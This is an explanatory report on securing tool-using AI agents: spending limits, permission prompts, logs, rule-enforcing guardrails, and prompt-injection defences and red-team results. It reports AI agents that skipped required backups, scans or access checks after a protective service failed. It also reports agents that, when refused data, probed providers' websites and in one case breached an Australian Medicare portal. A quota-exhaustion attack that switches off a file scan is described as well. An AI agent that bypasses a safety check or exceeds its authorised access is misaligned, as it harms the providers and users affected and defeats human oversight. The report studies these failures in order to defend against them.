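### Limits on size, growth and spending

A shorter history makes each call cheaper, but it doesn't stop an agent from making more calls. Zhang and colleagues therefore added four limits that the runtime checks before it sends a tool's output to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed versions of these limits.

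| Limit | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the prompt | 20,000 tokens per call and 50,000 per session |
| Growth since the previous call | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if growth exceeds 2,000 tokens |
| Repeated tool use | 5 steps in a row, 3 calls per step and 15 calls in total |
| Spending on the model | $0.10 per session |

All three versions stopped every one of the 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed against them. Without the growth limit, the other limits stopped most types of attack two to four calls later, after several times as much spending. Because recorded attacks don't change in response to a defence, the researchers also constructed seven sessions to test the limits, most of them designed to stay below the growth limit. The moderate version stopped all seven, and each cost at most about 10.5 cents. In 25 live attacks, the limits stopped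 23 sessions before the next call to the model, and the provider's own size limit had already ended the other two.

It is harder to avoid interrupting legitimate work. The moderate growth limit interrupted only 2 of 1,050 normal runs, but the moderate limit on repeated tool use interrupted all 60 of the longer tasks, which needed 8 to 12 steps. The ordinary lookup task would also fail under these settings, because its prompt passes 20,000 tokens on the eighth call. A single long documentation page, which Anthropic puts at about 25,000 tokens, would exceed both the size limit and the growth limit. When the researchers changed the repeated-use limit to apply only if the history was also growing abnormally, it interrupted none of the 60 tasks, though the spending limit still stopped seven.

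A spending limit that is slightly too low can waste money. In another test, agents worked on 24 tasks with a fixed limit of 10 cents each. They completed 13, and the limit interrupted nine others after the agent had passed nine of its ten milestones. Agents completed 22 tasks when the budget could rise to 16 cents as a program confirmed their progress. The average session cost more with the flexible budget (11.3 cents, compared with 9.9), but each completed task cost less (about 12 cents, compared with 18). Nobody tested a fixed limit of 16 cents, which might have worked just as well as checking milestones. Differences in caching may also have affected the result.

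The spending limit in the study counts only the model's charges, so the developer of a search agent has to add the search fees. It also acts only after a call has crossed the limit and cannot undo that call. The excess is small when a search costs half a cent, but one request to Tavily's research service can cost $2, or 20 times the budget. For expensive tools, the runtime should check the highest possible price before it sends the request.

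Some services offer protection themselves. Brave sells credit in advance, so a runaway agent can't spend more than the balance unless the owner adds to it. Anthropic's web search tool has an optional setting that limits the number of searches per request. A developer using a service that bills afterwards, such as One Call, needs a limit in the runtime.

Ready-made tools seldom include a limit. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public projects that provide MCP tools or connections, and found any of the four kinds of limit in only 17 (17.9%). One project limited cost, and none had all four kinds. The audit covered only code, so it would have missed limits that an owner sets elsewhere, such as in server settings.

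When the researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python software, the maintainers replied that the host application should limit how tool results enter the model's context. Zhang and colleagues agree, since only the runtime has access to the task, the budget and the decision to call the model again. A developer who connects the travel assistant to a new search tool should therefore assume that the tool has no spending limit, and set one in the runtime before the first call.

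## What does an agent do when a service fails or refuses it?

An agent that gets an error usually tries another way to finish the task. The model chooses the workaround, which is often harmless or even helpful. But some workarounds skip a safety check, and in 2026 some agents that could not get public data began testing the providers' websites for security weaknesses.

### The choices after an error

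Open-Meteo may refuse the travel assistant's request for Saturday's forecast because the assistant has sent too many requests. The assistant can then wait, retry, use another service, answer without the forecast, or stop.

Waiting works if the refusal is temporary. Open-Meteo has limits per minute, per hour and per day, so the delay could last from a few seconds to most of a day. The runtime has to delay the retry and limit how long the user waits.

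An immediate retry can work after a dropped connection but seldom after a rate limit error, and it may use up more of the quota. Well-designed runtimes wait longer after each failed attempt, which also reduces the load on an overloaded service.

Another service may have the missing data, but it would also receive the user's location and might charge for the request. The travel assistant has no second weather service, so the model may well use its other tool, web search, to find a forecast. It would then rely on a sentence from a web page instead of a number from a structured reply.

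Answering without the forecast is fine if the assistant tells the user that it couldn't get one. It is worse if the assistant presents typical weather for the season as the forecast. Stopping makes sense when the rest of the task depends on the missing data. This is rarely true of planning a day out, because the assistant can still suggest indoor activities, such as visiting a museum.

The right choice also depends on why the request failed. If a service refuses because the agent isn't allowed to see the data, waiting and retrying won't help, and getting the same data another way may be unauthorised.

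An agent under pressure to finish a task can easily choose a less safe way to do it. The user sees only the result, which usually doesn't show whether the agent followed its safety checks. An agent that stops when a check fails therefore looks broken, while one that ignores the failure looks successful. A developer who compares agents by the number of tasks they complete will tend to pick the one that ignores the failure.

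### When the failed step is a safety check

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents went ahead without a protection when the service providing it was deliberately made to fail. The 12 tasks were of three kinds. In the file tasks, the agent had to keep a copy of the original before changing or deleting anything. In the upload tasks, it had to scan the file and confirm that it had authorisation. In the database tasks, it had to validate its access before running a query.

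The researchers ran each task three times with each of seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, under three conditions: no added fault, random faults, and faults aimed at the protective service. Of the 756 runs, 747 ended normally. The researchers judged each run by its files, uploads and queries, so an agent could not pass by simply claiming it had made a backup. A run counted as a downgrade if the agent met a fault and then carried out the sensitive action without the required protection.

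| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Unprotected for any reason | Downgraded after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 251 | 33.5% | None possible |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 (3.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 249 | 49.4% | 41 (16.5%) |

Part of the gap between random and targeted faults arises because agents encountered one kind more often than the other. The first row is perhaps more worrying than the last, because the agent acted without the required protection in 84 of the 251 runs with no added fault. In the other two rows, the agent also acted without protection in about a third of the runs after subtracting the downgrades, so most of the unprotected actions in this experiment were unrelated to recovery from a fault.

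Of the 50 downgraded runs, 39 still completed the task. A test that checked only whether the agent had finished would have counted them as successes.

DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted-fault runs. GPT-4.1 mini had no downgrades either, but only because it tended to skip the protection from the start, as it did in 25 of 36 runs. Targeted faults raised the unprotected rate most for Qwen Plus, by 58.3 percentage points. Across task types, agents downgraded in 22.2% of the database runs with targeted faults, 17.9% of the upload runs and 9.5% of the file runs.

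In a second experiment, with four models and 1,296 runs, Ma and colleagues varied how often the service failed and how it reported the failure. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, downgrades rose from 7 of 36 runs after one failure to 20 of 36 when the service could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such pattern.

The wording of the error made little difference. Agents downgraded in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported a clear failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete check, and 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown status. In 68 runs, the agent went ahead with an unprotected action even after a verification tool had confirmed that the protection was missing. Better error messages would probably not have stopped these agents, because they already had the information they needed.

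### How an exhausted quota can switch off a check

An attacker can make a protective service fail without breaking into it. Ma and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent scans files through an outside API before uploading them. Another of the company's applications shares the agent's quota for that API. An attacker who controls that application can use up the quota, and the API will then reject the agent's scan requests. The upload service still works, so the agent can send the file unscanned.

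The attacker writes no instructions for the agent, so a filter that looks for prompt injection would find nothing. Ma and colleagues caused the failures directly rather than by exhausting a real quota, so their experiment tests how the agent reacts to failures but doesn't show how easily an attacker could cause them.

Something similar could happen to the travel assistant if its developer added a second weather service to check the first. If the second service refused a request, the assistant might pass on the first forecast unchecked. This would benefit an attacker who had already falsified that forecast, even if ordinary requests on a busy morning had exhausted the second service's quota.

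### Keeping the protection through a change of plan

Ma and colleagues' remedy is a program called ARGUS. The developer lists the protective conditions that must be true before each sensitive action, and the agent cannot change the list. After a failure, the agent may propose a new plan, which ARGUS can try out on copies of the files. ARGUS then checks the conditions again immediately before each real action.

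When a service fails, the agent can take different steps as long as they give the same protection. If the backup service is down, for example, the agent can copy the file with another tool before editing it. A copy made after the edit would not preserve the original contents, even if the agent used the same two tools and labelled the copy as a backup.

ARGUS was tested in 864 runs on four models, with and without faults. In a third of the runs the agents didn't have ARGUS, in another third it only blocked unprotected actions, and in the rest it also suggested how to continue safely. There were 97 losses of protection in the 288 runs without ARGUS and none in the 576 runs with it. The researchers point out that a correctly built gate should achieve this. The test doesn't show that a developer would manage to put every dangerous action in a real system behind such a gate.

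Blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. Under faults, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when ARGUS only blocked, and 21 of 33 when it also gave guidance. DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 with blocking alone and 35 of 35 with added guidance. Qwen Plus gained less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly needed the guidance.

ARGUS protects only the actions that pass through it. In a scripted test, its first version allowed all 112 actions whose permission had expired or changed since the original approval. A version that rechecked permission just before each action rejected all 112.

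The study covered files, uploads and databases but not weather or search, and some of its models date from 2024 and 2025. The method should suit a rule such as "scan every link before opening it", because a program can check that the scan took place. It is much less useful for requiring that a forecast be correct, because no program can confirm that in advance.

### What providers of public data experienced in 2026

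The most serious reactions to refusals in 2026 affected the service providers, and no attacker had arranged them. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a September 23 report for the research group Transluce, describes three cases found in the public records of a web security service. In each case, AI agents failed to get data in the normal way and then probed the provider's website for weaknesses, although their tasks were ordinary retrieval unrelated to security.

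| Dates in 2026 | Provider | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 25–26 | University of New Mexico's digital library | Not established |
| May 28 | Data USA, a source of American public statistics | Yes |
| June 20–21 | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Yes |

The two links are based on targets, methods and timing shared with an earlier group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. The agents made few attempts, and Cable and colleagues found no evidence that any succeeded, though they could not rule it out because the public records are incomplete. They also found similar agent activity from March 6 to September 16, and weaker signs in November 2025. They think the agents may have learned this behaviour during training. The evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it.

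On the day the report came out, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and wrote files to the portal's server. Albanese said the agent had kept running into blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

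Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government released in November. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. Its attempt at the institute came before the June 20–21 attempts that Transluce found, and time zones don't explain the difference, so agents may have tried the institute more than once.

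OpenAI had a written record of the breach by August 12 but did not notify the government until September 10, when it emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

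The opposition politician Jane Hume says that the government detected the breach only because OpenAI reported it, according to The Queenslander's *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026).

OpenAI apologised on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on October 6. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company had delayed because it wanted to investigate and give a full account. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, where models now receive stored copies of web pages. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff.

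The full extent of the intrusions is still unclear. Besides the Medicare agency, OpenAI named the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department as affected. It considered a fourth case, at the Institute of Health and Welfare, too minor to disclose because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That description is hard to reconcile with Transluce's finding that agents had probed the institute's site for weaknesses, even if every attempt failed.

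Reports about American websites also differ. The Queenslander lists the Securities and Exchange Commission among the sites that agents "infiltrated", whereas Smalley and Greig describe agents copying data that was already public and a failed attempt on the Department of Education's website. The same Queenslander article says Albanese claimed that agents had accessed "classified information" in dozens of cases, but in the words it quotes, Albanese mentions only unauthorised access.

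A government review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and predicts more incidents. It recommends that the government consider requiring AI companies to report such incidents within a set time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on November 10, but according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), no such requirement or start date exists yet. The government will also set up an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026).

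The Medicare breach involved an internal model with fewer safeguards, so none of this shows that a released product would behave the same way. The travel assistant could hardly behave that way, because its tools only run searches and fetch forecasts. An agent that has a browser or can run code has far more ways to respond to a refusal.

### What a provider can do

No one appears to have published a trial of how a provider's own measures change what agents do after a refusal, but the experiments and incidents suggest what some common measures can achieve.

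A clear refusal does more to help a well-behaved runtime than to restrain a model. The web's standard code for too many requests, 429, can include a time after which the client may try again, and the runtime can wait until then without calling the model. Code 403 means that the server refuses access, so the runtime can end the attempt.

The provider can also name a permitted way to get the data, such as an official download page. Guidance helped some agents in the ARGUS test, but it came from the agent's own trusted software. A runtime should treat advice in an error message more cautiously because, like any other tool output, it comes from outside.

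If an agent identifies itself, the provider knows whom to contact. Programs normally send a name with each web request, but any program can send a false one. An API key tied to a registered account is better evidence of who is calling, and the provider can suspend it without blocking other users. Identification might have shortened the delay in Australia, where the government depended on the AI company to come forward. However, registration makes public data harder to get, and a student who wants one table may give up.

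Separate limits for each client stop one user from exhausting another's allowance. Preventing the attack on a shared quota requires a separate limit for each application, because the attacker's application and the victim's may belong to the same customer. Limits based on network addresses, like those of Open-Meteo's free service, are less precise, partly because one operator can use many addresses.

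Such limits would probably not have stopped the probing that Transluce found, because any reasonable limit would allow a handful of requests. The provider still has to make sure that hostile requests fail. PM&C recommends that Australian agencies replace old technology and connect fewer systems to the internet. A public statistics site is also safer if its server holds only public files.

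## What do permission prompts, call limits and logs prevent?

Permission prompts and call limits control which tools an agent uses and how often. Logs help the owner find out what happened, but they prevent nothing by themselves. None of the three does much to control what the agent sends or reads unless a person or program also checks the content. IBM's travel assistant is a good test case because its guide ends with a "security-hardened" version that has a permission check, an audit log and rules on the order of tool calls. An earlier step in the guide adds a cap on memory.

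### Permission by name

The hardened assistant has a search tool, a weather tool and a "think" tool, which gives the model a step for reasoning before it acts. IBM wraps each tool in a permission manager and says the user will see a prompt every time the agent tries to use a tool.

The code shown in the guide uses a weaker check, asking the user to approve each of the three tools by name before the run starts. If the user refuses any of them, the program reports that startup is blocked. The code also handles permission errors during the run, so the wrapper probably checks again at each call. But IBM keeps the wrapper in a separate file, so it's unclear from the code shown whether the second check asks the user or just looks up the earlier answer.

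A user who approves "DuckDuckGo" before the run hasn't seen any queries, because the model hasn't written them yet. The approval covers every later search, however many the model runs, even if it adds the user's cancer treatment to one. Asking for approval can stop an agent from using a tool its user doesn't want it to have, which would matter for a payment tool but matters little for a forecast. The user also has to approve all the tools to start the assistant, so they can't get forecasts without allowing web searches.

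BeeAI, the framework IBM uses, has a more informative prompt built in. BeeAI's *RequirementAgent* describes a rule that pauses the agent before it calls chosen tools and shows the user the tool's name and input. A careful user could then notice the diagnosis in the query and refuse. But the prompt appears before the service replies, so neither version protects against a planted instruction or a false forecast in the reply.

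### How carefully will people read the prompts?

If the assistant worked as promised in IBM's text, the Philadelphia question would produce at least three prompts. The first would be for thinking, which sends nothing to an outside service. The busy travel website from the section on costs, with three searches and one forecast per question, would produce 4,000 prompts a day, not counting those for thinking. Nearly all would be for harmless calls.

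Neither IBM nor BeeAI gives figures on how closely people read permission prompts or how often they refuse them. In *Agents ask too many questions*, Virgil 文剛 complains that coding agents interrupt work to ask permission for web searches, and says it is tempting to respond by allowing more actions or turning on an automatic mode. This is one developer's opinion and doesn't measure attention, but it gives a plausible reason why users might switch off a strict control. Users who keep the prompts on could also start approving them from habit and miss a query that leaks a diagnosis, because it looks much like the harmless ones before it.

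On a public website, the permission prompt would go to the visitor. A visitor who uses the assistant as a free search engine will approve every search, so the prompt won't reduce the owner's bill.

A more practical approach is to ask only about actions with serious consequences. Lecture slides from UT Austin sort actions by how much they affect and how easily someone can undo them:

| Type of action | Examples in the slides | Default control |
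|---|---|---|
| Observing | Reading a code repository, inspecting logs | Automatic, with limited credentials |
| Local and reversible | Editing a working copy, running tests | Automatic, with a record of changes and cleanup |
| Shared and reversible | Drafting a proposed code change | Notify people |
| External and consequential | Sending email, deploying software | A person approves the exact action |
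| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting data, replacing a root key | Two people, or an emergency procedure |

For the fourth type, the program prepares the action in full, the person approves it, and the program checks that nothing has changed before acting. If the travel assistant could book hotels, the user would approve a particular room, date and price, and the approval would become invalid if a planted instruction later changed the hotel. IBM's approval by name is not tied to a particular action.

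A web search only retrieves information, but it doesn't fit neatly into the first type because the query leaves the computer and may contain private data. Searches could run automatically when the conversation contains nothing sensitive. Otherwise, the query needs to be checked.

### The order of calls

IBM's ordering rules require the assistant to think first. It may search only after it has called the weather tool, it may not call the weather tool twice in a row, and it must use both services at least once before it answers. BeeAI applies such rules by setting which tools the model may use before each call to it, so they don't depend on the model following instructions.

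The rules solve a problem with small models, which may skip the tools and answer from training. They also have a minor security benefit that IBM doesn't mention. The first weather request comes before any search result, so text on a web page can't influence it.

Requiring a forecast before every search can also spread an error, because a false forecast is then already in the context when the model writes a query. In the earlier example, a false code for slight rain led the assistant to search for outdoor events during a thunderstorm. If Open-Meteo refuses a request and the framework doesn't count it as a call, the assistant can't answer without a forecast and has to keep trying until a request succeeds or it reaches the framework's iteration limit.

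IBM's rules also set no maximum number of calls. BeeAI's own version of the example, which uses a question about Boston, is almost identical but allows at most two searches and two forecasts. The ban on consecutive weather calls does little to limit the total, because the assistant can alternate between weather and search, and it can run several searches in a row. BeeAI's loop detection and iteration limit offer some protection. Its list of settings also includes a maximum of 10 calls per tool, but it's unclear from the list whether that is the default.

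### The memory cap

IBM's cap of 20,480 tokens, which it presents as a way to limit how long private data stays in memory, doesn't do this in a short run. With the 2,000-token prompt and 3,000-token returns used in the section on costs, the history would pass the cap only after seven returns. The Philadelphia question needs about two, so everything the user typed would remain available for the model's next query.

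The cap would reduce the bill more. If it applied to the whole prompt and the runtime dropped the oldest results first, the 20-call lookup would use about 337,000 input tokens instead of 610,000, and the 100-call loop would cost about $3.90 instead of $30.10. But the agent would lose information, and in an experiment described earlier, agents usually failed tasks that depended on old results the runtime had deleted.

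The code for the hardened assistant leaves out both the cap and the warnings about planted commands that IBM wrote into the prompt in an earlier step. According to BeeAI, this type of agent starts with unlimited memory, so a developer who copies only the last block of code gets the permission check and the log without these two protections.

### What a log can show afterwards

According to IBM's text, the audit log records permission decisions and the agent's actions. The code shown itself writes entries only for a blocked start, a completed run and a run that failed for lack of permission. The entry for a completed run always reads "Philadelphia activities planned", even if a planted sentence decided the recommendation. The wrapper may add more detail, and BeeAI can also print each step of a run.

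To investigate a leak, the owner needs the exact query or address that left the machine. The runtime has to record this, because an agent's answer can look harmless after a leak and the agent can misreport what it disclosed. The owner also needs the service's reply to investigate a false forecast, and the number of calls and tokens at each step to explain a bill.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that records permission decisions along with the steps of a run, so that its owner can replay them. The paper lists "repudiation" among the threats the runtime addresses, meaning that nobody can establish which call or decision caused a failure. It makes no formal claim that the runtime keeps an agent safe, which is reasonable because the records mostly help after something has gone wrong.

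Developers who use a search tool hosted by a model company can log only the search data that company returns. OpenAI's *Web search* describes an option that lists every address the model consulted, often more than the answer cites. This list would help someone trace a false claim to a page the answer never mentions. Anthropic returns the query and each result's title and address, but it encrypts the page content, which the developer has to send back to continue the conversation but can't read. A log of these results therefore shows which pages the model received but not the sentence that led to a false claim, and the page may have changed by the time someone checks it.

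A log can limit losses if a program watches it during the run. An alert after 20 searches in a minute could stop a loop before the monthly bill arrives. Full logs carry their own risks because they can store keys and private queries, or pass an attacker's text to an agent that reads them.

### What counts as a call?

A maximum number of calls is the simplest protection against a runaway agent, but frameworks count different things. TanStack's *maxIterations* limits the number of turns the model takes. One turn can contain many tool calls, so an agent limited to five turns could run 50 searches if it requests ten each turn. TanStack recommends that developers who want to limit calls add a separate check before each one.

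Strands Agents, another framework, applies its limits to each run separately and restarts the count when the program reuses the agent. It checks them only between turns, so any calls the model has already requested will finish. These limits would stop a single loop but not a visitor who asks a new question every ten seconds. The owner also needs a limit for each visitor and one for the whole account.

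A low limit can make false information harder to correct. Some agents in the earlier experiments gave wrong answers because they stopped searching too soon. BeeAI's limit of two searches leaves the travel assistant one more search if the first returns a misleading result. That may be enough for planning a day out but wouldn't be for a medical question. Anthropic estimates that a question about a single fact usually takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more. A developer could base the initial limit for each type of task on these estimates and allow more searches when a program or person confirms that the agent is making progress.

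### Settings in hosted search tools

Model companies now offer several of these controls in their own search tools. Most are optional, and some have exceptions that a developer could easily miss.

| Setting | Where | Effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of searches | Anthropic | Caps searches in one turn of the conversation | Some searches from earlier requests in the turn don't count |
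| Allowed or blocked domains | Anthropic, OpenAI | Restricts which sites can appear in results | An allowed site can still carry hostile or false text |
| Stored pages only | OpenAI | Stops the search tool from fetching live pages | Stored pages can be old or hostile |
| Budget for returned text | OpenAI | Limits how much search text a run returns | The developer can only keep the standard budget or remove it |
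| Filtering by code | Anthropic | Removes irrelevant text before it enters the context | The model writes the filter |

Anthropic's search limit counts failed searches, even though Anthropic doesn't charge for them, so an agent that keeps sending invalid queries will reach it. But in newer versions of the tool, Claude runs searches from its own code by default, and if a turn continues over several requests, the limit doesn't count searches run this way in earlier requests. Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosted agents, has search on by default and sets no limit.

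Filtering search results by code reduces the number of tokens, but a passage planted to look relevant could well survive it. Anthropic's basic search qualifies for an arrangement under which the company doesn't retain customers' data, but its filtered search doesn't qualify. A developer whose users discuss medical treatment may therefore prefer to use basic search and pay for the extra text.

A list of allowed domains works best when the agent needs only a few sites. If the travel assistant could search only the websites of Philadelphia's museums and tourist office, the hotel's planted sentence and a newly registered imitation site would never reach it. The assistant would also miss a small festival with its own site. A list of blocked domains excludes fewer useful sites but stops only those already known to be bad. A list of allowed sites also needs occasional review, because a site can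 start publishing strangers' comments or its domain can get a new owner.

Anthropic accepts either a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, but rejects a request that contains both. OpenAI accepts up to 100 entries in each list, and its example uses both together. According to Posit, whose chatlas library connects programs to several companies' models, Google's search tool accepts blocked domains, but only OpenAI's and Anthropic's accept allowed ones. Posit's information may be out of date, since it doesn't list OpenAI as supporting blocked domains.

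Developers should test whether a filter works. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reports that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests with GPT-5.4 mini, or about 6%. This is one person's report about one model, but anyone can repeat the test by blocking a site that normally ranks high and checking the list of sources.

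OpenAI's search tool has a setting that limits it to stored pages. With this setting on, the tool should not contact a site while the agent is working, so an attacker would have trouble using a planted instruction to send private data to their server through a page request. The older preview version of the tool ignores the setting and searches the live web. Companies that use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud service can also control live access with an account permission, according to AWS's *Web Search*, so an administrator can withhold access without relying on each developer to choose the right setting.

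### Checking the request itself

The code shown for IBM's assistant doesn't check a tool's input or output. AWS recommends checking both against a fixed format and a policy before the agent continues, limiting the rate of calls, and having a person approve high-risk changes.

For weather, an ordinary program can do most of this. It can round the coordinates to two decimal places, reject a date outside the forecast period, and confirm that the coordinates belong to the city the user chose. BeeAI's permission rule is a convenient place for the checks that accept or reject a request. The developer can replace the terminal prompt with a function that receives the tool and its input and returns yes or no. The function could approve ordinary forecasts without asking anyone and show the user only the doubtful cases.

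A search query is harder to check. The program can limit the query's length and reject a user's name, address or account number if it knows them, but it can't list every phrase that would reveal a medical condition. BeeAI also allows custom conditions, but these normally run before the model writes its next call, so they can examine only the conversation so far. They could withhold the search tool after a user mentions an illness, but then the assistant couldn't search for a wheelchair-friendly event for someone undergoing treatment.

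The section on costs suggested storing each forecast for an hour to save calls. This also leaves fewer requests to check, reveals less to the weather service about when people use the assistant, and lets the assistant keep working during a short outage. The runtime should check each forecast before storing it, since one false reply would otherwise reach everyone who asks about Philadelphia during that hour.

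### Rules that depend on earlier steps

BeeAI's ordering rule can require a weather call before a search, but it can't compare the two calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that can. A developer writes rules about earlier calls, their inputs, their results and the current state of the tools. In one example, a shop's agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded and the order belongs to that customer.

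Agent-C keeps a record of the run. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the record and translates the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, then checks whether the extended record still obeys the rules. If it doesn't, the model has to write a different call. With models whose weights are public, Agent-C can check a call while the model is still writing it and change just one part. With closed models, it has to request a whole new call, which uses more tokens.

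The researchers tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With it, both reached 100% and completed slightly more tasks. The difference was larger for open models, as this comparison with two other guardrails shows. AgentSpec checks actions against rules, while DynaGuard asks another language model to judge them.

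| Guardrail | Average compliance, open models | Shop tasks completed, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Completed tasks rose partly because Kamath and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent also followed the policy. A guardrail can still reduce the number of completed tasks. With DynaGuard, compliance nearly doubled, but the agent completed fewer than half as many shop tasks as it did with no guardrail.

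A score of 100% means the system enforced the rules its developers wrote. It doesn't show that those rules covered every danger, and the tests didn't include search or weather services. For the travel assistant, a similar rule could allow a search only after a successful forecast whose coordinates match the city the user confirmed. This would block a search based on a forecast for the wrong Philadelphia, but it wouldn't detect a false temperature for the right one.

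### Intercepting dangerous actions

A developer who can't write a rule for every task can use a general set of rules for dangerous actions. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each action before it runs. The program has 170 rules, mainly about files, commands, network requests and passwords. It can allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it for review. It also looks for dangerous sequences of steps that each seem harmless, such as reading a sensitive file, encoding its contents and sending the result to an outside address. The developer can add a language model to judge unclear cases.

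AgentTrust gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 test cases that Yang wrote while developing the rules, and in 96.7% of another 630. Yang wrote the second set after settling the rules, but added more rules when the cases revealed gaps, and says the result doesn't measure performance on unseen attacks. More than half of the 630 cases were dangerous, a much higher share than an agent would meet in ordinary work. The accuracy figure also combines missed attacks with false alarms, so it doesn't show how often the program would interrupt normal use.

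If AgentTrust fails or can't reach the judge, it sends the action for review. This avoids the problem in the previous section, where some agents continued when a safety check failed. But when no rule matches and nothing looks suspicious, the program allows the action unless the developer has chosen a stricter default. A search for "indoor events in Philadelphia for cancer patients" contains no password, dangerous command or suspicious address, so it would probably go through. The stricter default would send that search and nearly every other one for review, so someone would again have to read all those prompts.

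## Can an agent be kept from obeying the text it retrieves?

A developer can keep retrieved text from affecting which actions an agent takes, but only by fixing those actions before the agent reads the text. Training, filters and warnings in the prompt are more common defences. They are meant to make a bad choice less likely, but the model can still act on what it reads. Even when the actions are fixed, retrieved text can make the agent's answer false or slanted.

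### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence to add is a note in the agent's instructions. At one stage of its guide, IBM adds such notes to the travel assistant's prompt to warn the model about commands planted in the text it reads. A warning takes a minute to write, adds a few dozen tokens to each call and can be used with any model.

A developer's warning against obeying retrieved text relies on the model recognising a planted command and giving the warning more weight than the attacker's words. An attacker can guess roughly what the warning covers. A warning against obeying commands on web pages doesn't clearly apply to a statement that visitors must book through a particular link, which could be honest advice.

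In the eBay experiment described earlier, which used a small model, a warning reduced leaks from every run to two-thirds of runs. The reminder tested in *SafeSearch* had very little effect. A strict warning can also make an agent ignore useful instructions, such as the museum's advice to book ahead.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list several defences, including stronger prompts, checks on the model's output and limits on its use. They also advise developers to assume that an attacker may recover the prompt. A warning in the prompt that lists the exact phrases to distrust could therefore show an attacker which phrases to avoid.

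### Training the model to resist

A company that trains models can attack them during training and reward them for staying with the user's task. This assumes that later attacks will resemble the ones used in training, so the company needs many varied attacks to train on.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can't produce attacks fast enough. OpenAI therefore trained a model to do this work through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. The company uses the weaknesses this model finds to strengthen its other models before release. It also reports that its latest models have "saturated" the commonly used tests, scoring too well for the tests to reveal much.

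Anthropic publishes attack rates in its system cards, which report its tests of each new model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, includes a test that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several model developers. The test has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which come from public competitions and had worked on more than one model. The attacks try to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data, deleting files or making a payment.

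The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | – | – | 24–53% |

The Claude models had no filters against prompt injection in this test, so their results mainly reflect training. However, Anthropic's filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology were on, and they passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. One attack succeeded in Opus 4.8's 1,653 runs, and four succeeded in the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Five successes are too few to show which model resists attacks better. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services,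 which may include extra protection, so the comparison could slightly favour those models.

The success rate of attacks also depends on what the agent is doing. Given up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it controlled a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. The last figure is the closest match for the travel assistant, which calls tools. But the attackers in this test wanted payments, files or secrets, while the hotel owner in the earlier example wants a recommendation, so a model that resisted every attack in the test could still recommend the hotel.

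Small differences between such figures mean little because the test changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts, based on the model's July system card. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, but Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the reported results, which probably explains much of the increase.

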